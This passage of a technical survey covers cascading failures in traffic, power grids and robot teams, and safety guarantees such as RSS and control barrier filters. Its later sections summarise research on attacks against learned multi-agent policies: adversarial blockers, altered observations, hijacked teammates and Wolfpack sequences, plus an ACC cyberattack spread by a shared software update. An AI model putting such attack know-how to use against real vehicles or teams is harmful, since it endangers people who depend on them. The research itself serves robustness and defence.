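A lagging driver responds at once but gradually. A real driver also takes time to notice that anything has changed. If the car in the earlier rule reacts to everything $\theta$ seconds late, a wave of frequency $\omega$ does not grow when

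$$\omega^2+k_1^2\tau^2+2k_1k_2\tau-2k_1\cos\omega\theta-2(k_2+k_1\tau)\,\omega\sin\omega\theta\ge 0.$$

The car with the 2 s gap still passes this test if the driver reacts with a half-second delay, but fails if the delay is a full second. Waves with a period of about 7 s then grow by roughly 15 per cent per car, because the driver is still braking when the car ahead has begun to speed up. Automation doesn't necessarily shorten the delay. Korbmacher and colleagues cite track tests in which commercial ACC systems took 1.7 to 2.5 s to respond.

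### How fast the frequency falls

On a grid, a sudden loss of generation affects every spinning generator within moments. At the normal frequency $f_0$, these generators store kinetic energy $HS$, where $S$ is their combined rating and $H$, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply that rating. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a small frequency change $\Delta f$ alters it by $2HS\,\Delta f/f_0$. Any gap between generation and consumption has to come out of this store, which gives the swing equation in its simplest form:

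$$\frac{2HS}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt}=P_{\text{generated}}-P_{\text{consumed}}.$$

If the grid loses generation $\Delta P$, the frequency therefore starts to fall at a rate of $\Delta P\,f_0/(2HS)$. Losing 2 GW on a 50 Hz system with $S=30$ GVA and $H=4$ s gives

$$\frac{2\times 50}{2\times 4\times 30}\approx 0.42\ \text{Hz per second}.$$

If nothing responded, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz, where load shedding typically starts, in 2.4 s. With half the inertia, it would take 1.2 s. Replacing spinning generators with solar panels and batteries lowers the inertia unless their inverters imitate that inertia.

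Frequency initially falls at the same rate whether the lost 2 GW came from two large units or from 400,000 rooftop systems of 5 kW that dropped out together. It keeps falling until reserves or load shedding close the gap between supply and demand. The disturbance does not grow from neighbour to neighbour, and it becomes a cascade only if the fall pushes other generators past their own frequency limits.

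### One device driving the whole grid

Two groups of generators at either end of a long line behave like two weights on a spring. If one group gets ahead, the line carries more power and pulls the groups back together, and they overshoot. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, reduce the swing equations for two such groups to

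$$\ddot\delta+2\zeta\omega_0\dot\delta+\omega_0^2\delta=F\sin\omega t,$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the groups, $\omega_0$ their natural frequency and $\zeta$ the damping ratio. The right-hand side represents a device that pushes power in and out at frequency $\omega$.

After a single knock, the swing dies away if the damping is positive. A forced oscillation lasts as long as the device keeps pushing, and can occur even in a well-damped grid, as *Feasibility of Pareto-Improving Damping Control of Forced Oscillations* (2026) points out. If the device pushes at the natural frequency, the angle swings $1/(2\zeta)$ times as far as under a very slow push of the same size, which is 5 times with 10 per cent damping and 17 times with 3 per cent.

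A device can disturb the grid even when it is working as intended. Chaudhary and colleagues analyse data centres that train AI models, where all the processors compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. They calculate that the power drawn by 100,000 processors would swing by 67 MW every cycle, and that the swing's component at the basic frequency of the cycle is a wave of 25 MW. On a standard two-area test grid with a natural frequency of 0.6 Hz, they calculate that a wave of that size would grow to about 265 MW on the line between the areas at 3 per cent damping, or 80 MW at 10 per cent. The build-up takes up to half a minute.

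A small change in timing can be a remedy in this case. At 5 per cent damping, lengthening the cycle from 1.67 s to 2 s nearly quadruples the number of processors the grid can tolerate, counting only the wave's fundamental frequency. A cycle of 3.3 s would be a poor choice because the wave's second harmonic would then fall on 0.6 Hz, the frequency of the original 1.67 s cycle.

Forced oscillations can travel far. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida swung by 200 MW at 0.25 Hz for 18 minutes, causing swings of 50 MW in New England, Chaudhary and colleagues report. Better damping reduces the response, but engineers widely regard finding and disconnecting the source as the most effective remedy, according to *Feasibility of Pareto-Improving Damping Control of Forced Oscillations*.

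### Overvoltage cascades

When the voltage is high, plants that absorb reactive power hold it down. If one of them disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power and the voltage rises at nearby plants. This may push another plant over its voltage limit, and when that plant disconnects, the voltage rises further.

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, measure how much of plant $i$'s remaining margin the loss of plant $j$ uses up. Leaving out a factor for the plant's transformer, this is

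$$K_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}\,Q_j}{h_i},$$

where $Q_j$ is the reactive power that plant $j$ was absorbing, $S_{ij}$ the voltage rise at $i$ per unit of lost absorption, and $h_i$ the margin between $i$'s voltage and its trip threshold. If plant $i$ trips without delay, it goes when the values of $K_{ij}$ for all the plants already lost add up to 1.

Suppose every trip raises the voltage at the remaining plants by 1 per cent, and four plants have margins of 0.8, 1.5, 2.5 and 5 per cent. A fifth plant trips for an unrelated reason. The resulting rise trips the plant with the 0.8 per cent margin, which brings the total rise to 2 per cent and trips the next one, and so on until only the plant with the 5 per cent margin is left. If the smallest margin had been 1.2 per cent, no other plant would have tripped.

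Albustami and Taha simulated this mechanism on a synthetic 2,000-node grid, which they adjusted to resemble Spain's before the blackout of April 2025. In one area, 26 renewable plants with a fixed power factor reduced their output by 708 MW over 48 s, and so absorbed less reactive power. The table shows the results of changing one condition at a time. "Separation" means that the area lost synchronism and its links to the rest of the grid opened.

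| Condition | First plant trips after | Plants lost before separation | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin 1% of normal voltage | 15.2 s | 16 | 19.2 s |
| Smallest margin 2% | 22.7 s | 14 | 32.7 s |
| Smallest margin 3% | 42.2 s | 4 | 59.4 s |
| Smallest margin 4% | 79.5 s | 1 | 81.7 s |
| 1% margin, trip delay cut from 1 s to 0.05 s | 14.2 s | 26 | 16.5 s |
| 1% margin, absorption artificially kept after trips | 15.2 s | 6 | 55.1 s |
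| 1% margin, plants control voltage | none | 0 | none |

Tripped plants cannot keep absorbing reactive power in practice, but simulating this confirms that the lost absorption drove the fast cascade. A larger margin slowed the cascade and reduced the number of plants lost, but a slow swing against the rest of the grid still grew until the area separated. Switching the plants to voltage control prevented both the cascade and the swing. The researchers had deliberately made this grid fragile, with a weak connection to its neighbours and a large surplus of reactive power. In a less stressed version, at most four plants tripped and none of 57 simulations ended in separation.

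### Share of bad agents or remaining margin

One careless driver can start a braking wave, but its growth depends on the share of cars that amplify it. Each following car multiplies the swing in speed by some ratio, so the last car's swing relative to the first's is the product of these ratios. Seven cars that each amplify a wave by 10 per cent and three that each reduce it by 20 per cent roughly cancel out, since $1.1^7\times0.8^3\approx1$. *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) calls a chain of cars head-to-tail string stable if this product is at most 1 for every wave, even if some of the cars amplify.

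Stabilising traffic may take a smaller share of automated cars than the standard frequency test suggests. On a ring road, that test matches the exact stability condition only when the number of cars is extremely large. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) checks directly whether any pattern of disturbance grows, and finds that a smaller share can be enough.

An attacker can make a car amplify disturbances instead of damping them, without making it drive strangely. *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles* (Wang, Shang and Stern, 2024) considers an intruder who adds $\delta$ times the car's speed to its acceleration command. This replaces the time gap $\tau$ in the stability condition with the shorter $\tau-\delta/k_1$. Setting $\delta=0.03$ is enough to make the stable car with the 2 s gap unstable. Hiding just over a fifth of the speed difference from its controller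 has the same effect. One such car among many stable ones does little harm, because the cars behind it damp the wave again. To make waves grow, an attacker would need to alter a large share of the cars, for instance through a shared software update.

A few devices that share a clock can do more harm to a power grid than many that misbehave independently, because a forced oscillation depends more on timing than on the number of devices. A thousand devices that each swing by 0.1 MW add up to 100 MW if they move in step, but typically to only about 3 MW if their timing is random. The grid's damping then determines how large its response becomes.

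If voltage margins are thin enough, the ordinary loss of one plant can start an overvoltage cascade without any bad agents. Even several malfunctioning plants may not start one when margins are wide. How far the frequency falls depends on the total power lost relative to the inertia and reserves available.

The mechanisms can also interact. Albustami and Taha note that connecting extra lines to damp an oscillation raises the voltage, which leaves less margin against an overvoltage cascade.

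### What linear models leave out

The traffic formulas assume small disturbances and unlimited braking and acceleration. If they also held for large waves, cars in a long enough unstable line would drive backwards. In *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following*, Li and Zhou (2025) add limits on speed and acceleration. They find that once a car reaches these limits, linear analysis overstates how much the car amplifies a wave and understates how late it responds.

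In one of Li and Zhou's examples, a loaded truck that can manage only 1 m/s² follows a car that speeds up and slows down at up to 3 m/s². The truck's settings give 0.48 in the stability condition, far below the threshold of 2, yet the truck did not amplify the wave in simulation. However, a truck that brakes more gently than the car ahead also closes in on it. Li and Zhou prove that the linear result still holds for waves too small to reach the vehicles' acceleration and braking limits, so an unstable line of vehicles can still turn a small disturbance into a large one.

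Designers can also limit a car's reactions on purpose. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) describes a controller that caps how strongly a car reacts to a large error in its gap to the car ahead, which avoids the strong reactions seen with the ordinary linear controller. In a simulation that started with large errors, some cars with the linear controller broke the speed limit to catch up.

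Lane changes are harder to include because the formulas assume that the order of the cars never changes. When a car cuts in, it instantly shortens the gap behind it and starts a new wave. Korbmacher and colleagues also list slopes, curves, wind, and engine and brake delays among the factors that simple models omit.

The strength of a resonance in a power grid depends on how heavily the lines are loaded. *Preliminary Study on Forced Oscillation of Power System with Quadratic Nonlinearity* (2021) found in a test system that as power transfer increased, the largest response grew disproportionately and occurred at a lower frequency. A device that is harmless at night could therefore cause harmful oscillations during the evening peak. In the same study, more inertia reduced the impact of a disturbance but lowered the damping ratio.

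Protection logic matters most in a cascade. Albustami and Taha combined a linear voltage model with trip thresholds and checked it against nonlinear simulations of 185 events on four test grids. The method flagged all 55 events that led to further trips within a second, along with five harmless ones. It was much worse at predicting how far a cascade would spread. Of the 264 trips it wrongly predicted, 258 were at plants beyond the first round of trips.

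An overvoltage relay usually starts a timer when the voltage at a plant crosses a threshold, and disconnects the plant only if the voltage is still too high when the timer runs out. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) calculates how much reactive power the grid must absorb, and how quickly, to lower the voltage in time. In one simulation on a 39-node grid, the loss of a large load immediately pushed the voltage at one plant over its threshold. The plant disconnected after 0.16 s, and nine more followed. When the grid's plants together absorbed an extra 48 MVAr of reactive power, the voltage fell far enough to reset the timer 0.028 s before it ran out, and no plant disconnected.

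Across 108 such events on four grids, this response prevented all 1,363 trips that occurred within two seconds without it. It can't help when a relay trips before the quickest control begins to act, which took 20 milliseconds in the model. Plants with such fast relays need a wider margin or a longer delay, set in advance. The result also assumes that a relay's timer resets as soon as the voltage drops back below the threshold. Some relays reset only when the voltage has fallen 2 per cent further. If a plant was already within 2 per cent of its threshold before the disturbance, its voltage would have to fall below its original level to reset the timer.

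## Safety guarantees that assume limits on what others do

A car surrounded by other cars on a motorway cannot make itself absolutely safe, because it cannot stop them from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to argue for a conditional guarantee that the car will not cause a crash as long as other drivers stay within stated limits. Their model, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

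They wanted a proof because test driving produces evidence slowly. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing through test driving that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require starting the test again.

### A safe following distance

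Suppose a rear car at speed $v_r$ follows a front car at speed $v_f$. Under RSS, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The parameters are:

- $\rho$, the response time before the rear car starts to brake
- $a$, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- $b_{\min}$, the weakest braking the rear car will then apply
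- $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The rear car's designer can measure and largely control $\rho$, $a$ and $b_{\min}$. Only $b_{\max}$ is an assumption about somebody else.

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s², the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s in the half second before it brakes. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore $10.25+55.1-25\approx 40.4$ m, or about two seconds of travel.

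Comparing stopping distances is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

The rest of the proof extends this from one braking manoeuvre to a whole journey. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must respond. It may accelerate at up to $a$ for $\rho$ seconds, but must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe. At the moment it does, the gap is still just long enough for the response to prevent one. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies, so by induction the rear car never hits the front one.

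A similar rule for sideways distance covers lane changes. Each car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic. If all cars on a multi-lane road follow the rules, none of them collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the single-lane part again in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

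The formula can still fail outside the conditions of its proof. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that it misses some crashes when the rear car has the better brakes. If the two braking figures in the example are swapped, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gains almost 1.9 m on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so any gap smaller than that ends in a collision. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula for this case.

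### When the front car stops faster than assumed

The table shows what happens if the rear car keeps its 40.4 m gap and brakes at exactly 4 m/s².

| Front car's braking | Gap needed | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | no impact |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 23 km/h |
| Stops instantly, for instance by hitting a wall | 65.4 m | 51 km/h |

Losing the guarantee doesn't always lead to a crash. If the rear car could brake at 8 m/s², it would need only 37.8 m to stop, so it would avoid a crash even if the car ahead stopped instantly.

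Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake. Setting $b_{\max}$ to infinity would remove the assumption, but the rear car would have to keep as far back as if the car ahead were stationary. In the example, with cars 5 m long, this would cut a lane's flow from about 1,590 to 1,020 cars an hour. The researchers instead want regulators to set reasonable values.

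Most vehicles cannot brake harder than about 10 m/s², according to Koopman and colleagues, but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. Uncertainty about the rear car's own brakes can matter even more. If ice reduces the rear car's braking $b_{\min}$ to 1 m/s² while the front car still has grip, the safe gap in the example grows to 206 m. Koopman and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to want to use a car that applies one set of worst-case values everywhere.

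### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The engineering association IEEE published a standard for assumptions about how other road users behave, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. In an overview of a late draft, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The draft covers seven common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists what a safety model must assume a limit on, such as the braking of the vehicle ahead or the speed of a pedestrian.

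The draft gives these limits as symbols, and the numbers chosen for them matter a great deal. A companion literature review lists average pedestrian speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at intersections, but a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. In two seconds, the average pedestrian covers 3 or 4 m and the running jaywalker 25 m. German regulation does supply a number for one limit, allowing an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, that means keeping a gap of 45.4 m.

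IEEE's working group has since issued IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to choosing and checking the values. The guide states that complying with either document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, so a car could use sensible limits and still hit a pedestrian its cameras missed.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

RSS also determines who is responsible for a crash, and a car can avoid responsibility without avoiding harm. *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* describes a hypothetical robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so other cars keep hitting it from behind. It is never at fault, yet it could have twice the crash rate of a human driver. The article is about crash statistics and doesn't mention RSS, but the objection applies to it. Under RSS, a front car's basic duty is only to brake no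 harder than $b_{\max}$, so in the worked example it could brake at 7 m/s² for no reason and still comply.

In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) replied to early criticism that RSS was only about liability. He wrote that human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that RSS reflects this. One of its five rules requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another. The car may cross a solid line to do this, and a green light doesn't entitle it to hit a car that is blocking the junction. The follow-up *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposed using the same kind of model in ordinary cars to keep them out of dangerous situations, whereas emergency braking acts only at the last moment.

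The reply answers part of the objection. The rule on avoiding crashes goes beyond assigning blame, but it applies only after another driver has failed to respond properly, so it doesn't forbid the needless braking that creates the danger. It also protects less than the safe distance does, because the car plans its escape assuming the other driver will carry on as before.

### The N-1 criterion

Grid operators make a similar assumption about how much can go wrong at once. The N-1 criterion requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. To check this, operators remove one element at a time from a computer model, calculate the resulting flows and voltages, and change their plans if any would exceed its limit. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW, operators may send only 1,000 MW through the pair, so that either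 line can take over the whole flow.

After a grid loses one element, operators need time to rearrange it before it can withstand another loss. They could also check for two simultaneous losses, but a grid with 10,000 elements has about 50 million possible pairs, compared with 10,000 possible single losses.

N-1 gives little assurance against many small units failing together, because it limits the number of elements lost, not the amount of power. A grid easily survives the loss of any one 5 kW rooftop solar system, so it passes the test however many such systems it has. But 400,000 of them with the same voltage threshold can disconnect together, removing 2 GW at once. Operators could include this risk by treating all devices with the same setting or software as one element, but they would need to know what settings and software those devices have.

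### Overriding an unsafe action

It is hard to prove much about a policy learned by a neural network. Engineers can add a runtime shield, or safety filter, which checks each action the policy outputs and replaces any that would lead to danger. The proof then needs to cover only the filter.

One common kind of filter uses a control barrier function, $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

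$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose $h$ is the distance a robot can still close before it is too near another vehicle, and $\alpha=0.5$ per second. If the other vehicle is stationary, the robot may approach at up to $0.5h$, which is 10 m/s when $h$ is 20 m. If the other vehicle might drive towards it at 5 m/s, the limit drops to $0.5h-5$. The robot may then approach at only 5 m/s when $h$ is 20 m, must stop when $h$ is 10 m, and must back away when $h$ is smaller. If it can reverse at no more than 2 m/s, it cannot meet this limit once $h$ is below 6 m.

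*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives conditions under which normal agents can keep a whole group safe despite the worst that adversarial members can do, even if the agents' controllers update at different times. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) provides similar guarantees for matrix-valued barrier functions. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), each uncrewed boat's controller allows for the worst possible steering by every other boat, so it doesn't need information about their intentions.

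*Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (2026) adds a filter to policies trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning. The filter calculates where each neighbour could be by the next step at top speed, then replaces the learned action with the closest action that avoids those positions.

*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) notes that an agent with a worst-case filter, which guards against its neighbours' worst actions, may find no acceptable action even when a central controller would find one. The filter can also be wrong, because a suitable $h$ is hard to find for a complex system and engineers sometimes train a neural network to approximate it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that one such filter kept only 46.4 per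 cent of 1,000 runs safe, and recommends controllers with a formal safety proof instead.

### The freezing robot

A robot in a crowd can run out of safe actions even when nobody is trying to obstruct it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. The planner predicts where each person might go, and the range of possible positions widens the further ahead it predicts. In a dense enough crowd, these ranges cover all the available space. The planner then classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres, although there is usually a way through.

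*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they would make room as the robot approached. A planner that predicts each person's path separately doesn't account for this.

Trautman tested robot navigation in 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. At densities near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people and the robot making room for one another did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The robot once hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

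*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) treats a complete stop as the extreme form of the problem and gives a milder example, an automated car creeping across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance was three times worse at densities of only 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre.

Expecting others to cooperate is also an assumption about them, and a malicious agent can refuse to make room. Wrongly expecting someone to make room is much more dangerous at motorway speed than in a dining hall.

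### Narrower assumptions

Recent work tries to rule out some of the worst cases while the car is driving. Koopman and colleagues had suggested dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own proven limits, so that the main uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right region. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text. Every two seconds, the model classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy and judges the weather and light. The system converts these labels into estimates of grip and visibility, which set RSS-based limits on braking, steering and following distance. A separate controller then chooses actions within those limits 20 times a second.

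In simulation, the car completed every trial and outperformed a conventional controller and one that used a vision-language model. But the guarantee depends on correct labels, and there is no label for ice. At 20 m/s, the car also travels 40 m between classifications, about the same as the safe gap in the worked example.

*SanDRA* (2025) assumes that other vehicles will make only legally feasible motions. It checks a language model's driving decisions against those motions and always keeps a fail-safe plan ready. A driver who runs a red light may therefore fall outside the guarantee. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) relaxes the barrier condition for neighbours that the robot has come to trust, which allows them to pass closer together.

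Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a filter that infers what kind of agent it is facing. The ordinary worst-case filter computes a safety value

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u}\,\min_{o\in\mathcal U}V\big(f(x,u,o)\big)\Big\},$$

where $g(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, $u$ the robot's action, $o$ the other agent's action and $f$ the state that follows. $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it plays its best against the worst opponent, and a state is safe if $V\ge0$. Removing actions from the opponent's set $\mathcal U$ can only raise $V$ or leave it unchanged, so more states count as safe.

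In Hu's example, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s or a Segway rider moving at up to 8 m/s. The car updates the probability of each from the person's movements and stops guarding against any type whose probability falls below 0.2. A simulated opponent trained to cause collisions learned to move ambiguously, which kept the probabilities close to even. Ambiguity mostly keeps the car cautious, but inferring the wrong type is more dangerous because the car then stops guarding against what the person can really do.

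Hu therefore certifies the filter only in situations where the inference should be reliable. In simulation, this allowed the car more freedom than a standard certification method did. The certificate is statistical. With a standard test of this kind, 688 random simulated runs without a failure give 99.9 per cent confidence that the chance of failure is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a billion would take about seven billion runs without a failure.

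## Simulated attacks on teams of learned policies

The hostile pedestrian in Hu's simulation learned by trial and error how to cause collisions. Researchers attack teams of learned policies in the same way. They train the team, freeze its policies, and then train an attacker to make the team fail. Because the other agents no longer change, the attacker can treat them as part of its environment, which leaves it with an ordinary single-agent learning problem:

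$$\min_{\pi_{\text{att}}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_t\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $\pi_{\text{att}}$ the attacker's policy. Frozen policies are a realistic target. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then stop changing it.

### Why trained teams are fragile

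Suppose two robots must lift a crate together. The team scores 10 if both lift, loses 50 if only one does, and scores 0 if both wait. If one robot's partner always lifted during training, lifting always scored 10, so the robot had no reason to check on its partner and learned to lift without checking. If the partner instead fails to lift with probability $p$, lifting scores $10-60p$ on average, which is negative once $p$ exceeds one in six. The robot could avoid this loss by checking first.

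*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar weakness in QMIX, a common training method. QMIX estimates the value of each agent's action and combines these estimates into a value for the whole team. It assumes that every agent will choose its best action, so the team value is inaccurate when one doesn't. Lin and colleagues suspect that the close cooperation behind these teams' success also makes them more vulnerable to the failure of one member.

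Better training may not remove the problem entirely. Gleave and colleagues note that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving. A car that always brakes for drivers who cut in is behaving correctly, but a hostile driver can delay it by cutting in.

### Observations, actions and messages

An attacker can interfere with a deployed team in three ways:

- **Observations.** The attacker alters what a normal agent senses, so the agent does the wrong thing while following its policy.
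- **Actions.** The attacker controls an agent and chooses what it does. The other agents correctly observe a teammate that is behaving badly.
- **Messages.** The attacker sends false information to agents that communicate. Many standard methods train agents that don't communicate once deployed, so this attack does not apply to them.

Attacks on a policy's observations often require detailed knowledge of the policy and continuous control of a sensor. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider such attacks impractical against a car, because the attacker would have to rewrite the camera image at every step. But anyone with a vehicle can join traffic and choose that vehicle's actions.

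Altering an agent's observations does harm only by changing its actions. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) found that a team trained to withstand bad actions also coped with altered observations, which it had never encountered, while a method built for altered observations failed against bad actions. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested two leading methods with standard training, QMIX and MAPPO, and found that neither was robust to attacks on actions.

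### The first attacks

Gleave and colleagues studied two-player games between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. The adversarial blocker needed less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner.

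To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78 per cent of games, but won 99 per cent against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, without needing to get in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

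Retraining the runner against this adversary protected it, but the same attack method produced a new adversary that beat the retrained runner, this time by tripping it.

Lin and colleagues attacked a cooperative team in five-against-five battles in the video game StarCraft II by altering the observations of one unit. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from about 99 per cent to zero. The changes were fairly small, totalling 8.3 on average across 96 inputs that each ranged from −1 to 1, but they did almost as much damage as controlling the unit directly.

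Lin and colleagues also tried simpler policies when they controlled the unit directly. A unit that acted at random throughout the game cut the win rate to 3.4 per cent and the reward to 11.1. This drop in reward was more than four-fifths of the drop caused by the best attack. Much of the damage may therefore come from having only four useful units against five opponents, rather than from the other units wrongly relying on a teammate.

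### Misleading teammates

A hostile team member can do more than stop helping. In adversarial minority influence, the attack that Li, Guo and colleagues designed, the attacker learns to change what its teammates do. Its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{damage}}+\lambda I,$$

where $r_{\text{damage}}$ measures the harm to the team and $I$ is larger the closer the teammates' predicted actions come to a set of target actions. A second learning agent chooses the targets during training, looking for the combination that harms the team most in the long run. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The attacker never sees the inside of its teammates' policies, and once deployed it acts only on its own observations.

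Li, Guo and colleagues let an attacker control one agent throughout each task. They compared their attack with four earlier ones in 12 simulated tasks, six in StarCraft and six in controlling the joints of a simulated robot, and theirs did the most damage in ten. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the controlled agent's teammates split up, arrived at different times and fired at different enemies when they should have concentrated on one.

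The researchers also tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new one, it lured one of the nine away to join it. The difference was statistically significant over ten trials per method. This is evidence that such attacks can work outside a simulator, but the failure was mild, since most of the robots still met.

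### Attacking the agents that help

When an attacker disrupts only one agent, the others can often compensate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces an attack that also targets the agents likely to help. The attacker forces one randomly chosen agent to act harmfully for one step. It estimates which teammates would change their behaviour most in response, then forces them to act harmfully for the next three steps. A separate model predicts when this sequence would do the most damage.

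In a StarCraft battle with eight units on each side, one such sequence per game reduced the win rate of a standard QMIX team from 97.6 to 11.4 per cent. On another map, with three units on each side, two sequences per game reduced it only from 99.2 to 84.4 per cent. The table gives average win rates over six maps, in per cent. The single-target attack combines several attackers that each disrupt one agent at a time.

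| How the team trained | No attack | Random interference | Single-target attack | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Against random interference | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Against single-target attacks | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Against Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Lee, Hwang and colleagues propose a defence called WALL, which trains the team under Wolfpack attacks. The agents that are free to act learn to fall back and protect the ones under attack. WALL's 93.4 per cent result was against Wolfpack attacks, which it had trained on. Its scores against random interference and single-target attacks are better evidence of general robustness, because it did best against both without training on either. A new type of attack might still succeed, as one did against the retrained runner.

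The Wolfpack attacker also relies on knowledge that an outsider who had hacked one car would not normally have. It chooses actions with a value function that scores the whole team's behaviour from the full state of the game.

### Finding the most damaging agents

An attacker who can take over only a few agents in a large team has to decide which ones. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 agents out of 64, so training a separate attacker for each possible group would take far too long. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this selection problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

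They instead estimate how much each agent would lose under the worst attack, without running one. The estimate subtracts a penalty from the agent's normal value. The penalty is proportional to

$$\epsilon_i+\xi+\epsilon_i\xi,$$

where $\epsilon_i$, between 0 and 1, is how far the attacker controls agent $i$, and $\xi$ is the average of this figure over the whole team. An agent therefore loses value through its own misbehaviour, through that of its teammates and through the combination. The estimates closely matched the results of actual attacks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 in two environments. The method then builds up the group one agent at a time.

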